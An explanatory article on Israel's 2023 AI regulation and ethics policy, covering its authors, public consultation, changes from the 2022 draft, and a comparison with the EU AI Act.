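# Israel's 2023 policy on AI regulation and ethics: its authors and its reception

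## What does the policy say, and what kind of document is it?

In December 2023 Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology published the country's first policy on the regulation and ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). It prepared the policy with the Economic Law Department of the Justice Ministry's Office of Legal Counsel and Legislative Affairs. The full version is in Hebrew. The innovation ministry's English summary, *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is headed "Responsible Innovation" and mostly covers the recommendations.

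The AI Policy, as the ministry calls it, is guidance for sectoral regulators, the public authorities that each supervise one field such as banking, insurance or medicine. It covers AI that private companies develop or use. It is not a statute and creates no duties, fines or licenses.

The ministries recommend sectoral regulation of AI, prefer soft regulation where it is enough, and advise against a horizontal law for now. Under sectoral regulation, each regulator makes the rules for AI in its own field. A banking supervisor might tell banks how to test a loan-scoring program for bias, and the rule would not apply to hospitals. A horizontal law is one statute that covers AI in every field. It might require anyone who uses an algorithm to make decisions about people to explain those decisions, whether the user is a bank, a hospital or an employer. Soft regulation consists of tools that nobody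 has to obey, such as ethical principles, voluntary standards and self-regulation. An association of online shops might publish a code under which members tell customers that a chatbot is answering. A shop that ignored the code might harm its reputation but would not commit an offense.

The document's authority inside government is less clear. *Proactive caution*, an article from the IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, dates the innovation minister's endorsement to 13 December 2023 and treats the paper as Israel's official AI policy from that day. Goldschmidt (2024), in *National strategies and programs for artificial intelligence*, a review for the Knesset, Israel's parliament, writes that the document "instructs regulators". That seems too strong, because the minister, Ofir Akunis, adopted the document's conclusions but only announced a plan to seek a government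 decision that would adopt the policy and direct regulators to follow it. The science news site Hayadan carried the announcement in *Israel adopts international principles for innovation and responsible use of artificial intelligence*. The government had not yet approved such a decision when the Israel Tech Policy Institute wrote its primer, *Israel's New AI Policy*. Banking and medical regulators do not answer to the innovation minister, so until the government acted, the AI Policy was advice to them from another part of the state.

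### The mandate

The ministry's authority to write the policy comes from two government resolutions. One of them, *Government Resolution No. 212* (2021), gave the innovation minister the lead on AI policy in regulation, data, ethics, civil international cooperation and the use of AI in the civil public sector. The minister was to prepare a national plan that took account of internationally accepted legal and ethical principles. The resolution's only example is the set of AI principles adopted in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. An inter-ministerial team under the ministry's director general had 180 days to submit recommendations.

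Resolution 173, the Government of Israel's *Reinforcement of the technological leadership of the State of Israel* (2023), followed on 24 February 2023, under a new government. In it, ministers recorded that the team had finished its work and directed the innovation ministry to set up a governmental knowledge and coordination center for AI, with the Economic Law Department as its legal adviser. Most of the resolution's AI section deals with funding of up to NIS 500 million between 2023 and 2026 for research, industry and AI projects in public services. This came on top of up to NIS 550 million for a first phase under Resolution 212. The paragraph on the center gives no sum. In December, the ministries recommended an "AI Policy Coordination Center", which the government had already ordered ten months earlier.

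### Seven challenges

The analysis behind the recommendations covers seven problems that AI raises in the private sector: discrimination, human oversight, explainability, disclosure, safety, accountability and privacy. The drafters call them "challenges" so that regulators would consider benefits as well as risks. The choice follows from the policy's guiding idea, responsible innovation, which holds that promoting AI and protecting people from its harms support each other. A year earlier, the minister then in office had described responsible innovation as a balance between the two in the draft policy, *מדיניות רגולציה ואתיקה בתחום הבינה המלאכותית בישראל* (Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology, 2022). "Balance" arguably fits the analysis better, since most of its seven entries describe a trade-off.

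Explainability is the clearest example of a trade-off that the policy leaves to regulators. AI systems commonly use machine learning to derive their rules from data, and often nobody can explain the resulting model's logic in terms a person could follow. The policy warns that arbitrary or mistaken decisions could go unnoticed and that the public could lose trust. It also recognizes that a broad duty to explain would be technically difficult and costly, might slow innovation, and worries developers who don't want to expose their intellectual property. Regulators have to decide when an explanation is appropriate and how detailed it should be. They would presumably set different requirements for a bank that refuses a mortgage and a music service that suggests a song.

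The policy treats human oversight similarly. If no person takes part in a decision, harmful outcomes and system errors can go unnoticed. But automation is much of what makes AI useful, and the drafters conclude that requiring human oversight is "not always possible or even desirable". They ask when a person must be involved and how to divide responsibility between the person and the machine. *תחולת הוראות חוק הגנת הפרטיות על מערכות בינה מלאכותית* (2025), a draft guideline from Israel's Privacy Protection Authority on how privacy law applies to AI, quotes a passage from the full Hebrew policy saying that the smaller and more remote the human part in a decision, the more pressing the question of who is liable for errors.

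The other entries need less explanation:

- Discrimination can enter through biased training data or through a stand-in variable, as when a postal code gives away a person's ethnic or economic group. AI can then repeat it on a large scale. The drafters add that a well-designed system can also reduce discrimination that already exists.
- Disclosure concerns people who do not know that they are dealing with AI, and companies that would rather they did not find out. The drafters connect concealment with disinformation and the manipulation of consumers.
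- Safety includes reliability and resistance to attack. Here the drafters expect developers to have reasons of their own to fix faults, so that only some cases justify a regulator's intervention.
- Accountability is difficult because civil and criminal liability presuppose a human agent, while AI systems act with some autonomy and in ways that are hard to predict.
- Privacy law restricts the reuse of personal data and calls for deletion after a time, while developers want large stores of old data for training.

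Privacy is also the field where the lack of an AI statute matters least, because Israel has had a general privacy law since 1981. In its 2025 draft guideline, Israel's Privacy Protection Authority interpreted this law as covering any AI model that stores or processes personal data, in training as well as in use. It added that anyone consenting to give information must be told that the other party is a bot if knowing this could materially affect their consent. So a company may have a binding duty to disclose its use of AI, even though disclosure is only a voluntary principle in the AI Policy.

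### Six principles for regulators

The drafters start from existing law. Contract, tort, consumer protection and privacy law apply to AI as they do to other products and services, and fields such as pharmaceuticals, vehicle safety, banking and insurance have their own rules. Intervention may be necessary where existing rules do not address the effects of a new technology, or where applying them leads to a socially undesirable result. Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology sets out six principles for those cases.

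| Principle | What a regulator should do |
|---|---|
| Sector-specific regulation | Judge whether AI in its own field needs new rules, looking at concrete needs and at the rules already in place, and stay consistent with a uniform government policy |
| International interoperability | Keep its rules in line, as far as possible, with those of leading countries and international organizations |
| Risk-based approach | Carry out a risk-management process, weigh the risks of a specific use against its benefits and safeguards, and lead companies to manage risk too |
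| Incremental development | Move in steps as the technology develops, and experiment through pilot projects and sandboxes |
| Soft regulation | Favor enabling rules when possible, and consider ethical principles, voluntary standards and self-regulation, supervised or not |
| Multistakeholder cooperation | Develop rules with industry, especially smaller firms, and with academia, civil society and the public |

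A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product in real conditions while the regulator watches and may relax some rules. *Israel Publishes AI Regulatory Policy Document* (Ravia and Hammer, 2023), a law firm's note on the Hebrew text, adds that the drafters want neutral regulatory tools that do not depend on any specific system.

The risk-based principle has the most effect on what a regulator would write, because it allows different rules for two products built on the same technology. For example, a regulator has reason to demand testing of an image-recognition model that reads chest scans but leave alone the same kind of model when it sorts holiday photographs, which carries much less risk.

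The policy qualifies both of its best-known preferences. The drafters want the need for horizontal legislation reassessed periodically, as experience accumulates and as problems common to several sectors appear, and they favor enabling regulation only "when possible". A regulator that finds voluntary tools inadequate can still issue binding rules if its own statute allows it, and none of the six principles bars it from doing so.

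Finance shows what sectoral work can involve. Israel's inter-ministerial team on AI in the financial sector brought together the justice and finance ministries, the banking supervisor, the Securities Authority, the Competition Authority, and the Capital Market, Insurance and Savings Authority. The sector therefore has four regulators, which have to coordinate before a customer can expect the same treatment from a bank, an insurer and an investment firm.

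### Six ethical principles

The ministries also recommend a set of principles for AI itself, which developers and users can consult as well as regulators. They based it on the OECD's 2019 principles, with some adjustments, so that everyone in the field would share a vocabulary. Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology had explained the choice in the 2022 draft: developed countries had worked out the OECD principles together, across differences in their legal and economic systems, and the result was an agreed common denominator. The six principles are these:

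- Growth, sustainable development and Israeli leadership: trustworthy AI should serve as a means to all of these and to social well-being.
- Human-centric AI: those who develop or use AI should respect the rule of law, fundamental rights and public interests, and in particular human dignity and privacy.
- Equality and non-discrimination: they should consider the risk of bias against individuals or groups, and bear in mind that AI can also promote equality.
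- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are interacting with AI and when a system is helping to decide about them, and they should receive an explanation they can understand.
- Reliability, robustness, security and safety: suitable measures, in line with accepted professional standards, should reduce safety and cyber risks throughout a system's life.
- Accountability: developers, operators and users should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for following the other principles.

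The Israel Tech Policy Institute remarks that some of the policy's principles are closer to goals than to ethics, and gives the first, on national leadership in innovation, as its example. The criticism is fair, because that principle does not help anyone decide how to treat a person. Elsewhere the wording is cautious. Transparency applies "to the extent possible and in appropriate cases", and the factors that limit it include intellectual property and the state of the technology, which the drafters had also weighed against a duty to explain. Human oversight, one of the seven challenges, has no principle of its own.

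The ministries say that the principles do not bind regulators or organizations and are not "a tool for legal interpretation". Without the second statement, a judge might use the principles to interpret a vague statute. If an algorithm turned down a loan application, for example, the applicant could not use the transparency principle to demand an explanation and, on the ministries' wording, could not ask a court to read a duty to explain into banking law either. The principles are a list of things to consider when designing a system or drafting a rule.

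### Other recommendations and the limits of scope

The ministries make four shorter recommendations besides the two sets of principles and the coordination center (an expert body to advise regulators). Regulators should map how the companies they supervise use AI and what risks follow. This is the only recommendation for which the English summary calls for "immediate" measures. The government should set up two forums, one where regulators and experts coordinate their work and one where industry, academia and civil society can point out gaps in policy. The innovation ministry should take an active part in international work on AI rules and standards. The government should also develop tools for responsible AI, above all a risk-management tool that would give regulators and companies common terms for describing and comparing risks.

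The summary sets no deadlines for any of this. Goldschmidt compared national AI strategies and found that Israel had defined relatively few tasks and left much of its strategy as declarations. South Korea's strategy, by contrast, has an appendix listing 100 concrete tasks and the ministry responsible for each.

The policy does not cover government use of AI. Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology says some parts could apply to public bodies as they stand, but the government was developing its public-sector policy separately. The Israel Tech Policy Institute reports that a separate government committee had this task, and notes that AI in public services may have far-reaching consequences.

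The ministries also put off addressing foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many purposes, and frontier AI, the most capable current systems. The English summary mentions both once, as a subject for future work. The policy covers the whole life of an AI system but concentrates on use and deployment, when a product enters a particular field and comes under that field's regulator. Banks, clinics and schools may all use the same foundation model, and no single sectoral regulator is responsible for it.

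## Who wrote it, and how was the public consulted?

Officials of Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology and its Ministry of Justice wrote the AI Policy. The innovation ministry listed their names and roles in the acknowledgements of the 2022 draft. Orit Farkash-Hacohen, the innovation minister at the time, commissioned the work and set its direction. Meir Levin, the deputy attorney general for economic law, and Hila Haddad-Chmelnik, the innovation ministry's director general, guided it.

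Tom Dan, a deputy director general at the innovation ministry, coordinated the work with Yosef Gedaliahu, a lawyer in the Economic Law Department. Amit Ashkenazi, a former legal adviser to the National Cyber Directorate, played a central part in the writing. Danny Horin, the innovation ministry's acting legal adviser, and Yuval Roitman, head of the Economic Law Department's regulation group, were closely involved. Gaya Harari Heit of the minister's office passed on the minister's priorities. Gal Koren of the Economic Law Department also receives special mention in the acknowledgements for dedicated work.

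Ashkenazi's background may have influenced the policy, but this is only a guess. Amir Cahane, a lawyer who reviewed the draft in a blog post, noticed that the draft and a pending bill on the National Cyber Directorate both rely on each sector's existing regulators and call for risk management and for mapping risks across the economy. However, Cahane does not mention Ashkenazi, and he describes the cyber bill as more centralized.

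The draft thanks twenty more people for their help, sixteen of them lawyers. It describes them as partners from the Office of Legal Counsel and Legislative Affairs and the rest of the government, without giving each person's office. Other sources give the positions of two of them. Ziv Katzir headed the national program for AI infrastructure at the Israel Innovation Authority, according to the IAPP. Cedric Sabbah directed international cybersecurity and IT law at the Justice Ministry, according to *Harnessing Innovation* (Ben-Israel, Matania and Friedman, 2020), a paper for the Council of Europe's AI committee. Sabbah had helped with that paper.

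It is unclear whether the same team wrote the final version, or whether the full Hebrew text credits different people. The English summary of December 2023 names no individuals. Levin was still in office when the final version came out, and Hayadan quotes Levin speaking for the Justice Ministry at the time.

### Earlier Israeli work

The drafters could build on work begun in 2018, when the prime minister launched the National Initiative for Secured Intelligent Systems to propose a national plan for AI. Isaac Ben-Israel and Eviatar Matania led the initiative, and hundreds of experts from universities, industry and government volunteered in fifteen working groups. Karine Nahon headed the group on ethics and regulation, which reported in November 2019.

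In the draft, Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology summarizes the recommendations of Nahon's group. The group wanted companies and other organizations to adopt ethical principles, and it built a tool to help decision-makers look for ethical problems in an AI system. It also recommended a coordination mechanism above the ministries to produce a single, clear regulatory policy, and suggested examining controlled regulatory environments, which are similar to the sandboxes in the AI Policy. Ben-Israel and colleagues, who led the initiative, describe a proposed tool for matching the regulatory approach to the risk of a given activity. Central coordination, supervised experiments and risk-based rules had therefore all been raised before work on the 2022 draft began. The initiative also had six ethical principles, but the drafters based theirs on the OECD's.

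In 2020 a committee led by Orna Berry and set up by TELEM, a forum of government research funders, recommended a regulatory environment that would encourage AI. In June 2021 the Economic Law Department and the Innovation Authority asked the public about regulatory barriers and possible rules, with an emphasis on trying out new technology. The department also commissioned a study of AI in financial services from researchers at Tel Aviv University. The study, delivered in 2022, gave the department some experience with AI in one sector before the draft.

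The earlier groups recommended much larger budgets than the government approved in Resolution 212. The Israel Tech Policy Institute reports that the National Initiative recommended NIS 10 billion over five years and the TELEM committee NIS 5.26 billion.

Resolution 212 also led to an inter-ministerial team whose work was the draft's most direct predecessor. The team discussed regulation and ethics while preparing the national AI program. The two ministries then continued from the team's meetings, doing the detailed staff work and writing the draft's professional annex.

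### The consultation and the change of government

Farkash-Hacohen published the draft shortly before she lost the power to carry it out. Her covering letter is dated 30 October 2022, two days before Israel's general election. The draft consists of a short policy paper, signed by the minister, with the principles she intended to adopt, and an annex of about a hundred pages. The annex reviews the technology, existing Israeli law and other countries' approaches, then sets out the recommendations.

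In the letter, she invited comments from the public, naming academia, industry and civil society organizations in particular, but gave no closing date. She wrote that Israel had never before opened government principles on the use of AI to public comment. She also planned to present the paper at the next conference of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body Israel had recently joined.

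At least two organizations responded, and each published its own response. The Israel Democracy Institute sent Horin and Roitman a legal opinion dated 24 December 2022. A new government took office a few days later, with Ofir Akunis as innovation minister. The comments had gone to civil servants involved in the drafting, which probably helped the work continue under a minister who had not commissioned it.

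The second response came from the Tachlith Institute, an Israeli policy institute, and the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center at the Hebrew University. Its signatories, Elad Gil and Tal Mimran, accepted the decision not to propose a horizontal law. They objected mainly to the proposed knowledge center, which would have no binding powers. They expected some uses of AI to escape regulation while others came under conflicting sets of rules. They asked instead for a national regulator who could give binding guidance to the sectoral regulators and reconsider their decisions when someone complained of harm.

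Gil and Mimran also wanted every regulator to use the same method for deciding whether a new technology needs new law. They took the method from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard. The regulator first works out what is uncertain. For a machine that diagnoses patients, for example, it may be unclear whether the rules on medical devices apply at all, whether applying them would serve their purpose, or whether the health ministry has the authority and skill to decide. The regulator then chooses whether to allow or restrict the machine while it gathers information. Finally, it extends the existing law, writes new rules or sets up a new regulatory regime. This method is more definite than the draft's principles, which list preferences without saying in what order to apply them.

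The institute also asked for earlier rules on accountability where AI directly affects fundamental rights. Gil and Mimran gave the example of social media, where governments let platforms develop automated content filtering with few obligations. By the time governments tried to regulate it, the platforms had become large and hard to change.

In its English summary, Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology says that the policy is based on "extensive consultations" with government departments, the Innovation Authority, civil society, academia and private companies. The ministry does not seem to have published the comments it received, the number of people who sent them or its replies. The two published responses support part of its claim, since they show that academics and policy institutes responded, but they do not show what companies asked for, even though the policy is about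 the private sector.

Akunis adopted the document's conclusions in December 2023, almost fourteen months after the draft.

### The conflicting dates

Sources give different dates for each version. The better date for the draft is 30 October 2022, which is on the minister's letter and which the Israel Democracy Institute, the Tachlith Institute and Cahane all use. The English summary gives 17 November. This is probably when the ministry announced the draft in English, because a footnote in *Responsible Innovation* links to an English page on the ministry's website with that date in its address.

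The three dates for the final version may belong to different events. The IAPP dates Akunis's endorsement to 13 December 2023. The Israel Tech Policy Institute dates the ministry's announcement to 17 December, and DataGuidance, a regulatory news service, gives the same date in *Israel* for both the announcement and the publication. The law firm AYR wrote in a client note on Wednesday 20 December, *A final version has been published of the Israeli Government's document* (2023), that the document was published "this week". The Israeli working week starts on Sunday, so this fits Sunday 17 December but not the 13th.

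The date 18 December appears in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents that reproduces the summary by Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology. That date may come from the ministry's website, since Zaltsman, Lestrel and Itzhaki (2024), in *Israel*, a legal guide, link to a ministry file with the same date in its web address. Probably the minister approved the policy on 13 December and the ministries published it on the 17th.

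### What changed between the draft and the final version

The final policy kept most of the draft after the change of ministers. AYR told its clients that the final document adopts the draft's principles with "concrete and important additions". Both versions list the same seven challenges, and their seven recommendations cover the same subjects. The table compares the minister's paper and the executive summary from 2022 with the English summary from 2023.

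| Subject | 2022 draft | 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal law | None at this stage, though the policy may change as the field develops | None for now, with a periodic review of the need for one |
| Ethical principles | Six, based on the OECD's and without legal force | The same six, partly reworded |
| Transparency | Consider the need to inform people who deal with AI or whom it affects, and the need to explain its decisions | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, tell them if it helps to decide about them, and explain the decision or recommendation |
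| Coordination center | A body in the innovation ministry to advise regulators, keep the policy up to date and provide information | Seven listed functions, a steering committee and a call for a sufficient budget |
| Risk-management tool | An inter-ministerial team, with regulators and industry, should prepare it | The coordination center should lead the work |

In the draft, Farkash-Hacohen noted that the position on legislation might change, but she did not ask anyone to check whether it should. The final version calls for repeated assessment, and according to the announcement carried by Hayadan, the steering committee is to examine periodically whether the policy needs to change. The English summary does not specify how often, or what evidence would justify a law. Cahane had wanted the drafters to go much further and start preparing for a future AI statute.

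The new wording on transparency is more useful to the people affected. Under the draft, an employer that uses software to rank job applicants should consider whether to inform them. Under the final version, applicants should learn that software helped to rank them and receive an explanation they can understand, where this is possible and appropriate. The drafters also added intellectual property to the factors that may limit disclosure, which gives the software's supplier an argument against a detailed explanation.

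The steering committee is the most concrete addition, though the IAPP says it would only advise. According to the Israel Tech Policy Institute, the innovation ministry's director general would chair it. The other members would be the center's director, the deputy attorney general for economic law, the finance ministry's budget commissioner, and the heads of the Regulatory Authority, the Privacy Protection Authority, the National Digital Agency and the Innovation Authority. The banking supervisor and the health ministry are not members, although the policy depends on regulators like them to write the rules. Industry and civil society are not represented either, but would take part in a separate forum.

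Some of the smaller differences may come from translation and abridgement. Under the draft's safety principle, for example, AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", even under foreseeable misuse. The English summary omits this, but Hayadan's account of the December 2023 announcement includes the phrase about unreasonable risk. The full Hebrew policy may therefore be closer to the draft than the English summary suggests.

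There is little evidence that the public comments caused the changes to the draft. The Tachlith Institute had complained that the draft paid no special attention to vulnerable groups such as minors, and that sectoral regulators would not deal consistently with general-purpose AI. The final version mentions vulnerable groups when it discusses disclosure, and it promises future work on foundation models. But there were other reasons to add both. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the draft appeared, and in a June 2023 briefing for the Knesset's science committee, Goldschmidt described generative AI as a catalyst for lively public debate. Resolution 173 had already ordered a center, which may also explain why the final policy describes it more fully. The final policy does not meet the institute's main request, because the center still has no power to bind a regulator.

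## Why did the drafters reject a general AI law, and how does that compare with the EU AI Act?

The drafters thought it was too early for a general AI law, but they did not rule one out. In the annex to the 2022 draft, Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology gave arguments on both sides. In favor of a general law, it said that the rules would be more uniform and that many of the basic problems with AI are similar in every field. It also said that if each regulator writes separate rules, some may contradict each other or leave gaps, and companies may not know what they have to do. The drafters conceded these points but recommended regulating AI sector by sector.

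### The drafters' reasons

The drafters rejected a general law mainly because AI has so many different uses. A program that recommends films has little in common with one that diagnoses disease, and they doubted that one set of rules could suit both. Even a general law would leave much of the sector-by-sector work to be done, because officials would have to decide what it required for each use.

They also worried that a statute would soon be out of date, because passing one takes so long that it might no longer meet the needs that prompted it. The history of the EU AI Act gives this argument some support, since the European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models. But legislators were able to add them during the negotiations, while the Israeli ministries left the subject for future work.

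It is hard to know when to regulate a new technology. Early on, regulators can influence it easily but don't yet know what harm it may do. By the time they know, the market has settled and change is harder. The drafters wanted to take small steps and, where possible, use regulations and procedures, which officials can amend faster than the Knesset can amend a statute. Meir Levin, the deputy attorney general who guided the work, also argued for moving gradually.

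Existing law made waiting more acceptable to the drafters. They thought negligence law, for example, was flexible enough for new technology because it relies on general questions, such as whether a developer should have foreseen the harm. They also cited a recent position of Israel's consumer protection authority that a children's website is responsible for the advertisements beside its content, even if the site does not control them and they depend on data from the child's device. They offered these as illustrations and did not claim that courts had settled the questions.

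Finally, they wanted to avoid rules that exist only in Israel. The Israeli market is small, so a foreign company might stay away if it had to adapt its product to special requirements. Israeli companies develop mostly for customers abroad. This is a good argument against an unusual law, but a weaker one against a law modeled on the EU's. The drafters recognized that leading countries disagreed about framework legislation and that Israel would have to choose between them.

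Israeli experts had given the drafters conflicting advice. The Tel Aviv University researchers who studied AI in finance for the Justice Ministry concluded that, at this stage, uniform principles for all fields had more drawbacks than advantages, although they wanted one government body to coordinate the rules. In 2019, Karine Nahon's group had proposed legislation for uses with medium to high risk, standards for those with low to medium risk, and no legal limits on the rest. The drafters cited this proposal to support sorting AI by risk but did not adopt its call for legislation.

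### The British and American models

The drafters wrote that many countries were doing without a general AI law, and named Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore. Britain was the closest model. In a draft policy of July 2022, the British government proposed principles for all sectors and left regulators to decide what each principle meant in their own field. Like Israel's, these principles were based on the OECD's. The government did not plan to put them into law. Regulators were to focus on uses with a real and clear risk and to try voluntary tools first.

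The British government also warned that small companies might not know which rules applied to them, that regulators might have overlapping duties and unequal powers, and that older laws might have gaps. The drafters therefore had reason to expect the similar objections that critics later raised in Israel.

The American model was a November 2020 memorandum in which the White House budget office told federal agencies to consider whether a new rule would make American industry less competitive, and to compare the risks of an AI system with the risks of doing without it. By that comparison, a system that makes mistakes may still be acceptable if people make more. The United States still has no general AI law. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) described three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law.

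### How the EU AI Act works

The EU AI Act is a single law that applies across sectors in every member state. The EU adopted the final version in 2024, so Israel's drafters had only the 2021 proposal, which they considered the most detailed legislative model of its kind. The EU also wanted to prevent member states from passing different AI laws, which would have divided the common market, a purpose that has no equivalent in Israel.

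The Act sets different rules for different levels of risk:

- **Banned practices** include harmful forms of social scoring (rating people on their behavior or character), manipulation that causes serious harm, and most emotion recognition at work and in schools. Police may use real-time face recognition in public places only in narrow exceptions.
- **High-risk systems** include many of those for hiring, grading exams and scoring credit, as well as AI that keeps products such as medical devices safe. Before selling such a system, the developer must manage its risks, check the training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and assess whether the system meets the requirements.
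- **Systems with limited risk** have duties of transparency. The developer of a chatbot, for example, must make sure users know that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious.
- **Other systems**, such as spam filters, have few or no new duties.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

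A company that engages in a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for most other violations is €15 million or 3%.

The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate these models, restrict their market access and fine their developers (The Next Web, August 2026, "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...").

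The EU has postponed the high-risk duties through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, described in The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules. The same amendment banned "nudification" apps from December 2026.

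The postponement gives some support to the drafters' caution, since even the EU was not ready to apply its central rules on time. However, the same duties still apply, from later dates.

### What the two approaches share

Israel's policy and the EU AI Act both sort AI uses by risk, and both would leave film recommendations largely unregulated. EU legislators listed the high-risk uses themselves, whereas in Israel each regulator has to assess the uses in its own field and then decide whether to act.

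| Subject | AI Policy | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for companies | None of its own; existing law and any sectoral rules apply | Binding duties that depend on the risk |
| Bans | None | A list of banned practices |
| General-purpose models | Left for future work | Duties for developers, with more for the most capable models |
| Government use | Outside its scope | Covered, except for military, defense and national security purposes |
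| Enforcement | Each regulator's existing powers | National authorities, and the Commission for general-purpose models |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover |

The EU system still relies on sectoral regulators. Financial supervisors, for example, will normally enforce the high-risk rules at the banks they already supervise. A horizontal law can therefore use a banking regulator's expertise, which the drafters saw as an advantage of sectoral regulation.

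### Israeli companies that sell to Europe

The difference between the two approaches is smaller for Israeli exporters. The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It can also apply when a system runs outside the EU but people use its output in the EU. An Israeli company that sells AI hiring software to a French employer will have the same duties as a French competitor, and will also have to appoint a representative in the EU.

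The AI Policy's principle of international interoperability could narrow the difference further. If an Israeli regulator accepted the documentation that the EU requires, an exporter could use one set of documents in both markets. But in the English summary, Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology asks for consistency with "leading countries" only "to the extent possible", so a regulator could follow Britain instead of the EU and still respect the principle.

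A company that sells only in Israel has none of these EU duties. Israeli customers may benefit indirectly if an exporter sells its EU-compliant version at home, but they cannot require it to do so.

### A lender's credit-scoring model

Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applicants, and nobody can explain how it works out the scores. It has learned to give low scores to people from certain neighborhoods, where most residents belong to one ethnic minority. The model isn't given anyone's ethnicity, but their address acts as a substitute for it.

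Under Israel's AI Policy, the lender's regulator would find out how lenders use such models and consider whether to require tests for bias. Until the regulator acts, the lender has no specific duty to test the model. The policy's ethical principles on bias and explanation do not bind the lender.

Existing law gives the applicant some protection. Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology pointed out that a law from 2000 prohibits discrimination in services to the public, including credit, and that a discriminatory result can help shift the burden of proof in a civil suit. The grounds that the drafters quote from the law include race, religion, nationality and country of origin, but not income, so a model that disadvantages poor people in general may be legal. The greater difficulty is that a rejected applicant sees only one decision and has little reason to suspect a pattern.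 Privacy law lets the applicant inspect and correct personal data in the lender's database, but this does not show how the model uses the data.

Under the EU AI Act, the lending model is high-risk. Its developer will have to check the training data for bias before selling it. Before using it, the lender will have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. The lender will also have to tell applicants about the model and, on request, explain the main elements of any decision that significantly affects them. A regulator could fine either company for not complying. The companies may still miss the bias, but in Israel the job of looking for it may fall to the rejected applicant.

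Until December 2027, a European applicant also has to rely on older laws, including the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

### The response from the Israel Democracy Institute

The drafters had used credit decisions as an example of why companies would want to regulate themselves. They expected developers to make sure their systems did not discriminate, because otherwise nobody would use them. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, Amir Cahane, Gadi Perl and Ori Freiman, mostly of the Israel Democracy Institute, used the same example to argue the opposite in their response of 24 December 2022. They warned that a company might use an opaque scoring model to discriminate between customers on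 forbidden grounds if it served the company's commercial interests.

The critics are more convincing on this point. A lender chooses the model, but discrimination harms the applicants, who usually cannot detect it. As the response acknowledges, self-interest is better at encouraging reliability, because a company loses money if its product keeps failing.

The critics also objected more broadly that voluntary rules depend on commercial goodwill. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon stopped or limited sales of face recognition to police in 2020, but Clearview AI, a smaller company whose business depends on the technology, continued. In 2021, a news investigation found that police in at least 24 countries had used its product. The critics also feared "ethics washing", in which companies encourage long discussions of ethics to delay regulation.

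Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues overstated their case by describing the draft as relying on soft regulation alone. The drafters allowed regulators to issue binding rules and advised more caution with soft tools as the risk increased. They also warned that self-regulation may protect rights too little and go unenforced, and that large companies may write standards that keep out smaller competitors. But the draft did not require any regulator to act, so a company could still face only voluntary rules for a risky use.

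The response argues that some uses of AI, such as social scoring and software that claims to recognize emotions, are dangerous enough to need a statutory ban, at least until the technology improves. Regulators could ban some uses in their own fields if their statutes allowed it, but no single regulator could stop social scoring by landlords, employers and shops alike. The drafters knew of this argument, because their survey covers a Council of Europe committee that had also proposed bans. Their reasons for waiting are weaker for bans, since a short list of them would not have to fit every use of AI.

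The critics added that regulatory sandboxes lose much of their appeal without binding law, because companies join them to get relief from rules. The drafters offered a partial answer they called a reverse sandbox. In a market with no rules, a regulator would set temporary conditions on a new technology and learn from the results, instead of banning it or regulating it in haste. This could work for credit scoring if the regulator has the legal power to set such conditions.

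The critics' "backyard" argument was that if other countries regulate AI and Israel does not, companies might come to Israel to develop or test what they may not use elsewhere. They pointed to binary options, high-risk bets on prices that firms in Israel sold to investors abroad until the Knesset made it a crime. They recommended adopting at least the EU's proposed bans, with exceptions only for national security.

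They also cited a 2022 study in *Frontiers in Medicine* by Elad Yom-Tov and Yishai Ofran as evidence that experiments had moved to countries with outdated privacy laws after the EU tightened its own. The study's title reports only that new data protection laws in the EU and California were "associated with" a move of clinical trials to countries with fewer protections. Trials can move for other reasons, such as cost, and the study is not about AI. The binary options case is better evidence because a harmful industry did operate from Israel while the law allowed it.

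The drafters could reply that interoperability was meant to protect rights as well as trade, since they wanted to prevent harm from outdated rules. This reply holds only if regulators adopt the foreign standards. The critics were most concerned about products for the local market, where no foreign law protects Israelis. They recalled that in 2022 the Privacy Protection Authority had considered giving data from the EU more protection than data about Israelis.

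Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues objected that the draft left out the public sector, where AI can affect welfare, taxes and policing. They argued that the public and private sectors cannot be separated, because companies sell the same products to both and the government's purchasing standards influence the private market. The drafters had left government use to separate work led by the Justice Ministry's Office of Legal Counsel and Legislative Affairs, which was to examine how it differs from private use, so the response is wrong to say they ignored the subject. Still, a face-recognition system sold to both a shopping mall and the police would come under two separate policies. Leaving out the public sector also put some of the bans the critics wanted, including the one on real-time face recognition by police, outside the draft's scope.

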